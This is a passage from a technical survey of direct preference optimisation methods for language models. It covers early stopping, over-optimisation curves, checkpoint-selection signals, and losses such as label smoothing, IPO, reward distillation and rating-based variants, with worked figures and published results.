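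With many pairs, some of this unevenness is useful because a mislabelled pair often conflicts with the others and gains its margin late. Stopping early can therefore leave many wrong labels unfitted. Label smoothing alone does not prevent the model from fitting them.

These figures assume gradient flow. With Adam, the margin can grow by up to about 0.05 per step at β = 0.1, given the gradients measured in the HelpSteer3 experiment. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.25% could then take as few as 28 steps, whereas under gradient flow it takes three times as long as reaching 1% did.

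### Proofs for logistic regression

The one-pair equation gives the strength of the regularisation but does not show that it helps. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that it helps in a simplified setting. The features are Gaussian, and the labels are drawn at random from a logistic model, so even the true weights misclassify some examples. There are at least as many features as training examples, so some weight vector classifies all the training data correctly and the loss has no finite optimum.

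| | Stopped at the right time | Never stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on new examples | Approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow | Goes to infinity |
| Error in predicted probabilities | Goes to zero as the data grow | Stays above a positive constant |
| Examples needed for near-optimal accuracy | Polynomially many under weak conditions | Exponentially many for some problems |

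For the problems in the last row, any classifier that fits all n training examples has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √log n. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 examples to 10¹⁶. The bound still holds after rescaling the weights, so fitting every example causes errors as well as overconfidence.

The proof uses the fact that, for any weight vector u, gradient descent stays within a distance ‖u‖ of u until the training loss falls below the loss at u. Until then, the weights are at most twice as long as u, so stopping training when the loss reaches that of a suitable u limits how large they can grow.

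In one version of the theorem, training stops when the training loss first drops to the loss that the true weights would have on the same data. However, computing that loss requires knowing the true weights, and Wu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not a practical algorithm. A team that has several annotators label each pair can at least estimate the loss. If 80% of annotators would choose the same response on a typical pair, the true preference probabilities have an average loss of about 0.50, so a training loss of 0.1 suggests that the model has fitted a good deal of noise.

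Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with a ridge penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt), where η is the step size and t is the number of steps. For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two solutions is at most 45 degrees, and the stopped solution is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. For a single pair, the penalised margin m satisfies m(1 + exp(m)) = ct. At ct = 100, the penalised margin is 3.36 and the stopped margin is 4.57, which is 1.36 times as large.

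The match does not always become exact in long runs. If the examples that limit the maximum margin span all the training features, the distance between the two solutions goes to zero for a suitable choice of λ at each t. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which this happens for every choice of λ, but the growth is so slow that it matters little in a run of ordinary length.

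For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss is logistic regression on feature differences. Training starts from the reference model, so the length of the regression's weight vector is the policy's distance from that model. The theorems don't cover Adam or a network whose features change during training. They also concern only the accuracy of the margins, and a policy's margins can match how often people agree even when most of its probability has moved to responses outside the data.

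### What stopping does to the derivation of DPO

The usual argument for DPO is that it solves the KL-regularised reward problem without reinforcement learning. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this argument assumes an unconstrained search over all policies. In practice, early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity all restrict the search. For example, training for one epoch at a fixed learning rate limits the search to policies that gradient descent can reach in one epoch. Their Theorem 3 shows that, within such a restricted set, the policy with the lowest DPO loss can differ from the one that solves the KL-regularised reward problem.

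This is because the two objectives measure distance from their common optimum differently. They lead to the same solution if the set contains that optimum, but to different compromises if it doesn't. Hu and colleagues compare this to the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence.

Two objectives with the same optimum can produce different policies if training stops early. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, 80% of people prefer A, β is 1, and the reference model gives A a probability of 1%. The DPO loss and the KL-regularised reward then have the same finite optimum, where A has a probability of 3.9%. At the start, gradient descent on the exact DPO loss widens the gap between the logits at a rate of 0.6. Gradient ascent on the KL-regularised reward widens it at only 0.027, because the policy rarely produces A and so rarely receives the reward for it. After the same short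 run, the DPO policy has therefore moved much further from the reference model. Changing the learning rate cannot correct this for a whole dataset, because the ratio between the two rates differs from prompt to prompt. On a prompt where the reference model gives A and B 50% each, the rates are 0.6 for DPO and 0.69 for the KL-regularised reward.

Hu and colleagues also tested the claim with three responses. They trained one policy with DPO and another on the KL-regularised reward, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew considerably further apart as it became stronger. Every preference probability in this test lay strictly between 0 and 1, so the DPO loss had a finite optimum, and the broken equivalence is therefore a separate problem from the missing optimum.

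On data with one label per pair, both problems occur together. Trained policies still resemble the reference model, more closely at larger β, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints such as early stopping. These constraints also invalidate the proof that DPO solves the original problem. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO often works well, but conclude that it should be judged by how its loss behaves under the constraints of real training.

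Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, goes further and suspects that DPO's success comes from luck, randomness and hyperparameter tuning, including early stopping. The post includes no experiment, and Cho wrongly argues that the original DPO loss is close to zero when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The loss at that point is 0.69, and its slope is half the maximum.

The two-stage method is less exposed to this objection. Azar and colleagues credit underfitted reward models with keeping its policies close to the reference model, and they suggest early stopping as a way to give DPO some of the same regularisation. Early stopping is only a partial substitute. If a reward model stops training with a gap of 4.57 on some pair, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy in the second stage has a log-ratio gap of 46 nats on that pair, the same as DPO stopped at a margin of 4.57. But the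 second stage has its own optimum, which also determines the probability of every other response, whereas stopping DPO early leaves those probabilities wherever the optimiser happened to move them.

### Quality over the course of training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to measure over-optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model play the role of the annotators. It labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised policies against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

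R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model

and a and b are fitted constants.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that don't use a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve above fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and about as well as a quadratic in d.

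The table shows, for both of the better-fitting curves, the share of the best possible gain over the starting model that remains if training stops at the wrong time. It assumes that each curve starts at zero gain.

| KL divergence relative to the best value | Gain kept, logarithmic curve | Gain kept, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% | 75% |
| ½ | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

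Stopping somewhat too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. On the logarithmic curve, training has lost the whole gain by the time the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its best value.

In the runs with the loosest constraint, the best checkpoint came after only 25% of an epoch. There were only about four checkpoints per epoch, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high KL divergences and its quality declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The IPO result fits the theory, since IPO's loss has a finite optimum for the margin. But SLiC's loss also has a finite optimum, and SLiC behaved much like DPO. Quality can still decline under such a loss if it peaks before the margin reaches the optimum.

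*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and got worse over the rest of the two epochs. These included two methods with extra terms meant to prevent this decline, one for supervised fine-tuning and one penalising length.

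They explain the early peak by expanding the DPO loss for small margins:

log(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ log 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The last term penalizes large margins. If the responses were sampled from the current policy, the term's gradient would be proportional to that of the reverse KL divergence, so it would act as a true KL penalty. Offline training uses fixed responses, so the two gradients stop being proportional once the policy has moved away from the model that generated them. In an example with four responses, the gradients were nearly parallel at large β but could be more than 90 degrees apart at small β.

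The expansion is also inaccurate at larger margins. It has a minimum at m = 2, which the real loss lacks. At a margin of 1 the two differ by only 0.005, but at a margin of 4 the expansion gives 0.69 and the real loss is 0.02. DPO's built-in regularisation therefore acts only early in a run.

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose works as an automatic stop. They multiply the loss of each pair by a weight, capped at a maximum:

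weight = (π(w)/π_ref(w)) · (π(l)/π_ref(l))

This weight equals exp(2s), where s is the average change in the two log-probabilities, so a pair loses influence as likelihood displacement lowers that average. A pair with the average changes seen in the Pythia-410M run would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. At β = 0.01, the method settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats with no decline in quality. If the weight only multiplies each update, it slows the drift but doesn't give the loss an optimum. The run stops because the weights of its pairs have become negligible, including those of any pairs the policy has not yet learned to rank.

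### Epochs and learning rates in published runs

These early peaks conflict with a well-known recipe. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, now many generations old, using DPO on 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They set β = 0.1, with batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. After one epoch, or about 2,000 updates, the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, which would usually count as severe overfitting.

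Yet the best model was trained with DPO for three epochs. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, compared with 7.00 after one epoch. Its win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval was 90.6%, compared with 86.1% after one epoch. But when supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used the same comparisons and the same β. One of their starting models was a public supervised version of Zephyr. With every model they tested, DPO's win rate rose in the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

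| Study | Model | Learning rate | β | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷, all weights | 0.1 | Three epochs, the longest run tried |
| Barla and colleagues | Several, from 7B to 34B | 10⁻⁵, LoRA | 0.1 | In the first few epochs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Not compared here | 0.01 | 30–40% of the data, for most methods |

The results are compatible, because the number of epochs does not measure how far a policy has drifted from the reference model. With a higher learning rate or a smaller β, a policy can drift further in a third of an epoch than it otherwise would in three. The two learning rates in the table also apply to different parameters, so their ratio of 20 is not the ratio of the drift speeds. The Zephyr runs may have ended before the decline began.

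A published number of epochs is therefore usable only with the rest of its training recipe. Even then it may not transfer, because the random seed alone can greatly change the speed of the drift, as Xu and colleagues found.

### Which signal to follow

Loss on held-out comparisons, the obvious signal for when to stop, selected the wrong checkpoint in Barla and colleagues' DPO runs. The checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses were associated with better win rates. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues had likewise found little or no relation between a checkpoint's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy in ranking pairs. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

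One likely reason is that the held-out loss measures calibration. As with reward models, it rises once the margins are too large for the model's error rate, which happens at a gap of only 11 nats with 25% errors and β = 0.1. But users see only the answers, which may still be improving at that point. The theorems by Wu and colleagues support stopping to keep probabilities calibrated, which is a reasonable goal for a reward model but only an indirect one for a policy.

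Choosing when to stop by win rate seems practical, although Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is no solution because nobody can monitor the quality of generated answers during training. In their experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter model for one epoch took 3.61 hours, while generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts took about 30 minutes on one GPU of the faster type they used. Each check would therefore take 14% of an epoch's training time, or about 3% with 200 prompts. The checks can also run on saved checkpoints after training, and Barla and colleagues themselves report each method at its best epoch in their main comparison. Their evidence counts only against stopping by evaluation loss.

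| Signal | Cost of one check | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | None | The drift per epoch depends on the learning rate, β and the seed |
| Training loss or accuracy | None | Keeps improving after quality has started to fall |
| Held-out loss | One forward pass over a few hundred pairs | Its minimum marks calibrated margins, which may not give the best answers |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Answers to a few hundred prompts | The best value differs between models and losses |
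| Reward-model score | The same answers and one forward pass on each | Can rise because of a bias, such as a preference for length |
| Judged win rate | The same answers and a large judge model | Sampling noise, biases of the judge and rare failures |

A KL budget can detect drift that the loss misses, but it is a poor target on its own. Rafailov and colleagues found that the relationship between KL divergence and answer quality varies with model size, so a budget from a small pilot model may be wrong for a large one. Two training methods can also produce answers of different quality at the same KL divergence.

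Scoring the answers with a reward model is the easiest way to measure them directly. Gao and colleagues showed how these scores become misleading when a policy is trained to maximize them. Choosing among ten checkpoints optimizes the score far less than thousands of training updates do, so the risk is smaller here. The risk is greatest when the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the policy, because the two may then share the same errors.

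A large judge model has its own biases. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and answers from models trained on its outputs. An average win rate can also hide a serious failure on a few prompts. For example, a general chat benchmark might not have shown the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues measured.

Noise in the measured win rate makes it hard to choose between checkpoints of similar quality. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 3.5 percentage points, and with 805 prompts it is 1.8. If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 4 points better than it is with 200 prompts. In practice, the checkpoints are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly shared and the exaggeration is usually smaller.

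### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

The following steps combine cheap checks during the run with a few expensive ones afterwards.

1. **Set aside the test material first.** Take a few hundred held-out comparisons, two separate sets of 200 to 400 prompts, and tests for any behaviour that must not get worse, such as refusals or mathematics.
2. **Save checkpoints early and often.** Quality can peak in the first quarter of an epoch, so save at about 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the first epoch, and every half epoch after that.
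3. **Log the drift at each checkpoint.** Record the log-ratio gap, the log-probability of preferred responses and the KL divergence. End the run if answers become repetitive or hit the length limit, or if the KL divergence passes about four times the best value from a comparable earlier run.
4. **Judge the answers.** Generate answers to the first set of prompts from every checkpoint and compare them with those of the starting model, using a judge that adjusts for length. For an 8-billion-parameter model, six checkpoints with 200 prompts each would take about 45 minutes at the speed that Barla and colleagues report.
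5. **Prefer the earlier checkpoint when two are close.** Compare the two or three best directly with each other. With 400 prompts, a win rate below about 55% is within the noise, and on the over-optimisation curves stopping early costs less than stopping late.
6. **Confirm the choice on fresh material.** Use the second set of prompts and the behaviour tests. The score from the first set is too optimistic, because it determined the choice.
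7. **Keep the chosen checkpoint instead of repeating the run with fewer steps.** With a learning rate that falls in a straight line to zero, the first 30% of the steps contain 51% of the total step size. A new run planned to end at 30% would therefore drift less and would have to last 51% of the original steps to match the total.

If a new run is unavoidable, for example because the data have changed, the old step count is only a starting guess. The KL divergence of the chosen checkpoint is a better guess if the model and loss are the same, but the final decision should still be based on the judged comparison.

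## Changing the labels or targets so that an optimum exists

DPO has no finite optimum on a pair with one label because its loss treats the label as certain. A developer can make the label less certain or replace it with a finite target for the log-ratio gap.

### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), the usual form of label smoothing for policies, assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε, below one half. If L(w, l) is the DPO loss with w as the preferred response, the new loss is

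(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm

Its slope with respect to the margin m is ε − σ(−m), which is negative below m = log((1 − ε)/ε) and positive above it. The minimum therefore lies at that margin. Dividing it by β gives the log-ratio gap in nats:

| ε | Optimal margin | Gap at β = 0.01 | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 460 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 220 | 22 | 2.2 |
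| 0.2 | 1.4 | 139 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 41 | 4.1 | 0.41 |

A finite optimum can still be far away. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the gap is 22 nats, so reaching the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by 3.5 billion.

*ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels from both human and language-model annotators. Those rates would put the optimal margin between 0.41 and 1.4. But using one rate for all pairs is crude. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most methods for noisy labels don't explicitly handle pairs that carry no preference. If two answers are equally good, the right margin is 0, but smoothing at ε = 0.1 pushes the margin to 2.2, which corresponds to 90% agreement.

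Modelling the label errors more exactly would remove the optimum again. If labels flip with probability ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Even with this noise, a single label is most probable if the true preference is unanimous, so the probability keeps rising as m grows. At ε = 0.1, the loss, which is the negative log of this probability, falls from 0.69 at m = 0 towards 0.105 but never reaches it. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the cDPO loss as an upper bound on this exact loss, and only the bound has a finite minimum.

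Methods that estimate the noise during training can have the same problem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is, alternating between judging which labels are wrong and updating the policy. If an annotator is 90% reliable and Bayes' rule combines this figure with the policy's own prediction, the log-odds that the label is right are m + log 9, where m is the current margin. The optimal margin is therefore always 2.2 above the current one, and training on a single label never reaches it. The estimates can still help in an ordinary run. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% under DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%.

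*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair instead. If the weight only multiplies a DPO loss, it changes how fast the pair's margin grows but not the limit it approaches, unless the weight is 0.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested smoothing in 2024, on models that are now many generations old. The table compares smoothing with ordinary training and with their robust correction. In the film-review task, 40% of the labels were wrong.

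| Test | Ordinary | Smoothed | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DPO: sentiment score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, reward model and reinforcement learning: sentiment score | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2 Large: improvement in win rate | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B: improvement in win rate | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

Smoothing helped when it was part of a reward model's loss but hurt in all three direct tests. If the smoothing rate in the film-review task matched the 40% noise, the optimal margin was only 0.41, so the loss would not have pushed the smoothed policy far from its starting point. Sentiment scores favor policies that move far, which may explain part of the result.

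### Soft labels

When several annotators judge the same pair, the share who chose A can replace 1 − ε in the smoothed loss. This gives the right margin for a split vote, but an infinite one if everyone agrees. Adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the margin finite. The optimal margin after n unanimous votes is then log(n + 1), which is 0.69 for one vote, 1.39 for three and 2.40 for ten. A fixed ε would give all of these pairs the same margin, although ten votes are much better evidence than one.

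Some losses that use soft labels still have no finite optimum. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the DPO margin by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. The factor is 0.9 at p = 0.95 and 0.1 at p = 0.55, so uncertain pairs have little influence. But as the margin of a pair with p = 0.55 grows, its loss still falls, though more slowly, and never reaches a minimum.

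Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues propose for reward models, creates soft labels without extra annotators. After each pass over the data, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In their neural network experiments, they gave the prediction a weight of 0.7, so a label of 1 would become 0.72 if the model predicted 0.6.

The method has no fixed loss to minimise, because the labels change along with the model. Zhu and colleagues analyse it with two differential equations, one for the reward gap of a pair and one for its label. They prove that both stop changing only when the gap is 0 and the label is ½. A run that continues long enough would therefore lose the information in the votes. The method still needs a stopping time, because the fit is useful only after the rewards have had time to match the votes and before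 the labels have moved much.

The theorem overlooks unanimous votes. In that case the paper's own equations lead to a final reward gap g that satisfies

g(1 + exp(g)) = R

where R is the speed of the reward updates on that pair divided by the speed of the label updates. The gap is 0.05 at R = 0.1, 0.40 at R = 1 and 3.36 at R = 100. This is the same equation that gave the margin under a ridge penalty. Since R is proportional to the number of comparisons, a rarely compared pair ends with a small gap, which is what the method is for.

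Zhu and colleagues tested data smoothing on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, treating labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. With ordinary training, test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, but with data smoothing it kept falling. A small policy trained against the ordinary reward model over-optimised within a few thousand steps. When the reward model was trained with data smoothing, the policy's true reward kept growing. The implementation also restored the checkpoint with the best validation results after each epoch, which may account for some of the stability.

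### IPO's squared loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap itself. Azar and colleagues derive it by changing the reward in the KL-regularised problem from log-odds, which are infinite for a unanimous preference, to a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Their weight on the KL penalty, τ, plays the role of β.

1. Let g(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response from the distribution μ that produced the data. With g as the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).
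2. The normalising constant cancels when we compare two responses, so their optimal log-ratio gap is (g(y) − g(y′))/τ. This is never larger than 1/τ.
3. One could therefore fit the policy by minimising the average of (h − (g(y) − g(y′))/τ)², where h is the policy's current gap. But g is unknown.
4. A single vote can stand in for the unknown difference. Let I be 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that the average of (h − I/τ)² differs from the loss in step 3 only by a constant. The proof needs y and y′ to be independent draws from μ, and uses the fact that h is a term for y minus the same kind of term for y′.
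5. Each recorded comparison counts twice, once in each order. The preferred response contributes (h − 1/τ)² and the reversed order contributes h². Half their sum equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant.

The loss for a pair is therefore (h − 1/(2τ))², so the target gap is 0.5 nats at τ = 1, 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01.

If everyone prefers response A to response B, and both μ and the reference model are uniform over the two, then a response drawn from μ is A half the time and B half the time, so g(A) = ¾ and g(B) = ¼. The optimal policy gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability of A tends to 1 for every τ.

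Azar and colleagues also prove that the optimum is unique if μ and the reference model give positive probability to exactly the same responses. As a function of the logits, the loss is a sum of squared differences between pairs of logits, plus linear and constant terms. It curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all logits, which doesn't change the policy.

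Without the condition on μ, IPO allows the same harmful ties as DPO. If a third response C never appears in the data, the loss at τ = 1 is minimized whenever A is 1.65 times as likely as B, no matter how likely C is.

When each response has its own logit, the IPO loss on a finite dataset always has a minimum at finite logits. That minimum fixes the relative probabilities of any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons, whichever response won each comparison. DPO has such a minimum only if the votes form cycles. With a log-linear policy, IPO becomes ordinary least squares on feature differences, which has a finite solution even if the data are separable. A finite solution isn't guaranteed for a full language model, but the loss is always higher for a gap far above its target than for one at the target.

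### Distilling a reward model

IPO gives every pair the same target, whether the preferred answer is slightly or vastly better. Reward distillation takes the target from a separately trained reward model r. Fisch and colleagues minimise

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − m)²

for each pair, where m is the policy's margin with y₁ in the place of the preferred response. A reward difference of 2 gives a margin of 2, or a gap of 20 nats at β = 0.1. Any model that outputs finite scores gives finite targets.

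The policy with the lowest distillation loss also solves the KL-regularised problem for that reward, at every positive β (their Theorem 1). This holds because the KL-regularised solution has zero distillation loss on every pair. Any policy with zero loss must have the same log-probability differences between all responses, and since probabilities add up to 1, it must be the same policy. As in IPO, the theorem requires the training pairs to cover every possible response. Distillation can come closer to meeting this requirement, because the reward model can score pairs that no annotator has seen.

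Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a length bias planted in the training data. They relabelled all the comparisons with a reward model that served as the oracle, so they could also use its score to measure the results. They then built seven training sets of 30,000 comparisons, and the rate at which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. The oracle itself leaned towards longer summaries, so the sets that favoured short ones were harder. All policies started from PaLM-2-XS, an old Google model.

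They compared DPO and IPO with four variants:

- Plain distillation used one reward model trained on the same biased comparisons.
- Pessimistic DPO added a forward KL penalty to the DPO loss.
- Pessimistic distillation added that penalty to the distillation loss.
- The ensemble version used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. It matched whichever one fitted the policy best on each batch, and kept the penalty.

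Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most half of the comparisons, all three distillation variants beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60%, plain distillation was the best and again beat DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation variants, which suggests that the distilled targets mattered more than the penalty.

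The gains almost disappeared on ordinary data. On Anthropic's Helpfulness comparisons, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the results were:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Plain distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
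| Plain distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Plain distillation and DPO tied exactly. Distillation therefore looks more useful as protection against a biased dataset than as a general improvement.

### Adding ratings

Many preference datasets also contain a rating for each answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes three losses that use the rating gap, which is the difference between the two answers' ratings.

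RIPO adds a multiple of the rating gap to IPO's target, so it keeps a finite optimum. ML-RDPO adds a squared term to the DPO loss:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (ρ − m)²/(2V)

Here ρ is the rating gap and V is the assumed variance of its errors. The minimum is where m = ρ + Vσ(−m), slightly above the rating gap. For ρ = 1 and V = 1 it lies at m = 1.23. The third loss, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the margin inside the DPO loss. This only shifts the DPO curve, so on a single label the loss keeps falling forever. (RDPO is unrelated to robust DPO, which some papers abbreviate as rDPO.)

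In theory, ratings can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The known error bounds for methods that use only comparisons grow exponentially with the range of the true rewards. DPO's bound contains the square root of exp(4R), where R is the largest reward, and exp(4R) is about 3,000 at R = 2 and 485 million at R = 5. Viano and colleagues prove that RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid this exponential growth if the ratings are accurate, and that moderate rating errors don't eliminate the benefit.

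In experiments with Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, RDPO had the highest average win rate on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, followed by ML-RDPO. Both ranked ahead of DPO, IPO, SimPO and plain reward distillation, even though only ML-RDPO has a finite optimum on one-sided labels. The ratings seem to have mattered more than the shape of the loss at large margins.

For a pair with a single label, the methods lead to very different gaps at β = 0.1:

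| Method | Optimal gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | log((1 − ε)/ε)/β | 22 nats at ε = 0.1 |
| One vote plus an imaginary vote on each side | log 2/β | 6.9 nats |
| IPO | 1/(2β) | 5 nats |
| Reward distillation | Reward difference/β | 20 nats for a difference of 2 |
| ML-RDPO | (ρ + Vσ(−m))/β | 12 nats at ρ = 1, V = 1 |
| Geometric averaging, RDPO | None | Grows forever |

The same β therefore gives different strengths of regularisation in different methods, so comparing them fairly requires tuning β separately for each.

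### When a consistent comparison shrinks the gaps

Fisch and colleagues object that, in a chain of comparisons, IPO can shrink the gap between two responses when given more evidence that one is better. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C. At β = 0.1, IPO puts 5 nats between neighbours and so 10 nats between A and C. Now add a vote for A over C, which agrees with the other two. Its target is also 5 nats, and the best compromise puts 3.3 nats between neighbours and 6.7 between A and C.

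The effect grows with the length of the chain. For n responses in a consistent order, adding all the missing comparisons shrinks the gap between the first and the last from n − 1 times the target to 2(n − 1)/n times the target. With ten responses and a target of 5 nats, the gap falls from 45 nats to 9.

In IPO's derivation, the optimal gap between two responses is the difference between their probabilities of beating a random response, divided by β. If A, B and C are equally common in the data, A beats a random response with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6, so the correct gap between them at β = 0.1 is 6.7 nats. The gap of 10 nats was too large because the derivation assumes independent draws from μ, which would sometimes pair A with C.

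Label smoothing has the same property to a lesser degree. At ε = 0.1, the extra vote reduces the margin between A and C from 4.4 to 3.3, a fall of 26% compared with 33% for IPO. The objection still holds in practice for both methods, because the size of a gap depends on which pairs someone happened to compare. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such chains, though shared parameters can force similar compromises between prompts.

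### Errors in the reward model

Distillation copies the reward model's mistakes, including mistakes in the scale of its scores. As the tests for reward models showed, a reward model trained on separable data has no finite best fit either, so its scores depend on when training stopped. Fisch and colleagues trained theirs for a fixed 3,000 steps with batches of 64, about 6.4 passes over the 30,000 comparisons. The policy's optimum was finite, but its location could depend on how long the reward model was trained.

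At β = 0.1, the UltraFeedback head that Pukdee and colleagues trained would give an average distillation target of 113 nats, but its accuracy on new comparisons justified an average of only 15. Before distilling, a developer can correct this by multiplying all the scores by one constant, as *WildReward* does.

A multiplier cannot correct a wrong ranking. It is somewhat reassuring that plain distillation beat DPO in the planted-bias experiment, even though its reward model had learned from the same biased comparisons. The ensemble did better still on the harder sets. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy most often matched reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. But the researchers knew that length was the problem and chose the subsets accordingly. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward-model run brought no gain, so the method may offer little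 protection against an unidentified bias.

### Both probabilities can still fall

Label smoothing, IPO and distillation all set a specific target for the log-ratio gap of a pair. Like DPO, they do not constrain the average of the two log-probability changes, so likelihood displacement remains possible even at the optimum.

One remedy is to give each response its own target. In the notation of Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, the Cal-DPO loss is

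log(1 + exp(b − a)) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²

where a and b are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. At β = 0.1, the optimum is very close to a = 5 and b = −5. The average change there is 0, so displacement would raise the loss. This explains why the preferred responses became slightly more likely under Cal-DPO in the Pythia-410M comparison. The target is out of reach if the preferred response already has a probability above exp(−5), or 0.7%, but long responses are almost always far less likely than that.

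With distillation, a developer can also sample responses from the policy during training, pair them with responses from the dataset, and score the pairs with the reward model. If the policy has moved its probability to a poor response C, pairing C with a dataset response A raises the loss until C becomes less likely. With IPO, the same correction would need a new human label.

### IPO against a well-tuned DPO

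Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with three or four responses, and left language models to future work. *ConfPO* (2025) notes that many DPO variants, including IPO, do not consistently improve on standard DPO.

In the most careful comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method the same supervised starting point and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They tested summarisation with Llama 3.2 3B, general instruction following with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a repeat with Mistral 7B, and mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. After tuning, every other method performed about as well as DPO or worse.

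Losses that compare the two responses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, did better than losses that treat each response separately. This difference between losses mattered most. Cal-DPO treats each response separately, so its protection against displacement may come with worse performance. The methods differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

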